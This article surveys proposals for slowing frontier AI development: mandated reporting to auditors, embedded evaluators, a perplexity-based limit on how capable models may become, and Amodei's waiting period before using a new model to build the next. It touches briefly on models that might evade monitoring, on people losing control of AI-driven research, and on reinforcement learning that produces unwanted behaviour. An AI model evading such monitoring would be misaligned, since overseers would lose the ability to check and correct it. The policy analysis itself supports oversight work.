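Lengthening the observation window first requires knowing what is happening in it. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report standard figures to government and outside auditors. Existing rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which figures companies must report.

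The figures they propose on how research spending is split between staff, experiments and running AI would help economists estimate the returns to research effort. AI's share of research contributions, together with the pace of efficiency gains, might show that an explosion was beginning. Incident reports and descriptions of how companies supervise their internal systems would show whether people were losing control of the process.

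Governments could see changes in these figures months before the resulting models went on sale, which is early enough to be useful. But they could not tell from the figures whether an acceleration would continue, for the reasons Ord gives, and they would learn little about what the next model would be like. Chan and colleagues admit that even defining the start of an intelligence explosion precisely is tricky.

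Evaluators working inside the companies could learn more, because they could examine a new model while it is still in training, question the people who built it and read incident records that a company would not publish. Chan and colleagues compare the idea to the inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at power plants. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to give evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

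Through METR's investigation at Anthropic, outsiders learned about unreleased models sooner than they otherwise would have, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. A law could give evaluators the right to pass such evidence to a regulator in confidence, though every additional person with access makes a leak of valuable methods more likely. Evaluators also have no better theory of generalization than developers do, so they can't make surprises predictable, only ensure that people outside the company hear about them.

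### A limit based on perplexity

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, went further on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose that developers agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first limit, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

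Their preferred measure is perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity restates a model's loss as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, so a loss of 0.7 is a perplexity of about 2. Its big advantage is that developers can forecast it before they start a large training run and measure it during the run, before further training has turned the model into a capable agent. A limit on perplexity could therefore stop a system from being built, whereas most tests of ability can be run only once a system exists.

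On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but raised three objections. His first, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that follows pretraining. IT之家 reports the comparison he used, which lists each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

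| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, also had similar losses, so the measure would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in between. Pretraining has improved quickly again since then, so the measure is more relevant now than it would have been in 2025.

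Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model less capable. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce behavior that people don't want. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

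Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the delay to look for better training methods. They might take a much larger step as soon as the limit rose. Researchers would have had more time to prepare but fewer intermediate models to learn from.

Pachocki had already conceded that loss leaves out gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between companies that use different test data. He and Kaplan disagree mainly about how far loss can be relied on. Kaplan would add measures of finished models' abilities, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. These are closer to what people worry about, but most are available only once the model exists. Loss would therefore be more useful for deciding whether to start a training run, and Kaplan's measures for deciding how the trained model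 may be used.

### Waiting before building the next model

Amodei had called for a slower pace in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, set out principles for a law that would let regulators block a model if it passed a threshold of ability without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power. One reason may be that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Kaplan's figures as reported by IT之家, so a limit at that level would not have affected them.

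Amodei also proposes a speed limit on self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model, a company could use it for safety work but not to develop the next frontier models. Safety researchers would therefore get to use the model before capabilities researchers, which addresses the fear that AI will help capabilities research more than safety research.

The wait could matter a great deal in a fast takeoff. If progress were ten times as fast as today and each of the four doublings produced a separate model, four waits would add between eight and twelve months. The time from precursors to AGI would rise from 1.8 months to between 10 and 14. These figures are upper limits, because a company could keep working with its older models during each wait, or put all four doublings into one model and wait only once.

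Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which would add less than two months in the same example. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critique on techtrenches.dev, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. Evaluators inside the company could check both, which would make the waiting rule much more credible.

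### What delay costs and who controls it

People would lose a lot from delaying AI if it turns out to be as useful as its developers hope. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would produce many such cures, postponing it by a year would postpone all of them. It would also postpone AI that could protect computer systems against attack. And a delay is much less useful if safety researchers don't use the extra time well.

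Governments could also abuse the power to slow AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might let a government hold back every company except one it favors. Regulators who could stop a training run would have great influence over some of the world's most valuable businesses, and would often have to act on disputed evidence. Public criteria and the right to appeal would make abuse harder, but appeals take time, and the rules exist partly because time may be short.

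A limit that binds only some developers can also give the others the lead. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals were being as careful, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei rejects a complete halt because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing ways to verify international agreements, and options for pausing particular work in data centres, before anyone needs them.

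Some critics think pacing is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A permanent ban would not require predicting when AI is about to become dangerous, but regulators would still need to measure when a system had come too close to being uncontrollable, and existing measures do that poorly.

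Byrnes is pessimistic for a different reason. He guesses that brain-like AGI could train on about one consumer graphics card, so tens of thousands of groups might be able to build it once the method was known. Inspecting a few companies and their data centres would then achieve little. He thinks a deliberate slowdown would probably require a group with a large lead to keep its algorithm secret and use that lead for testing, and that this would gain months at best.
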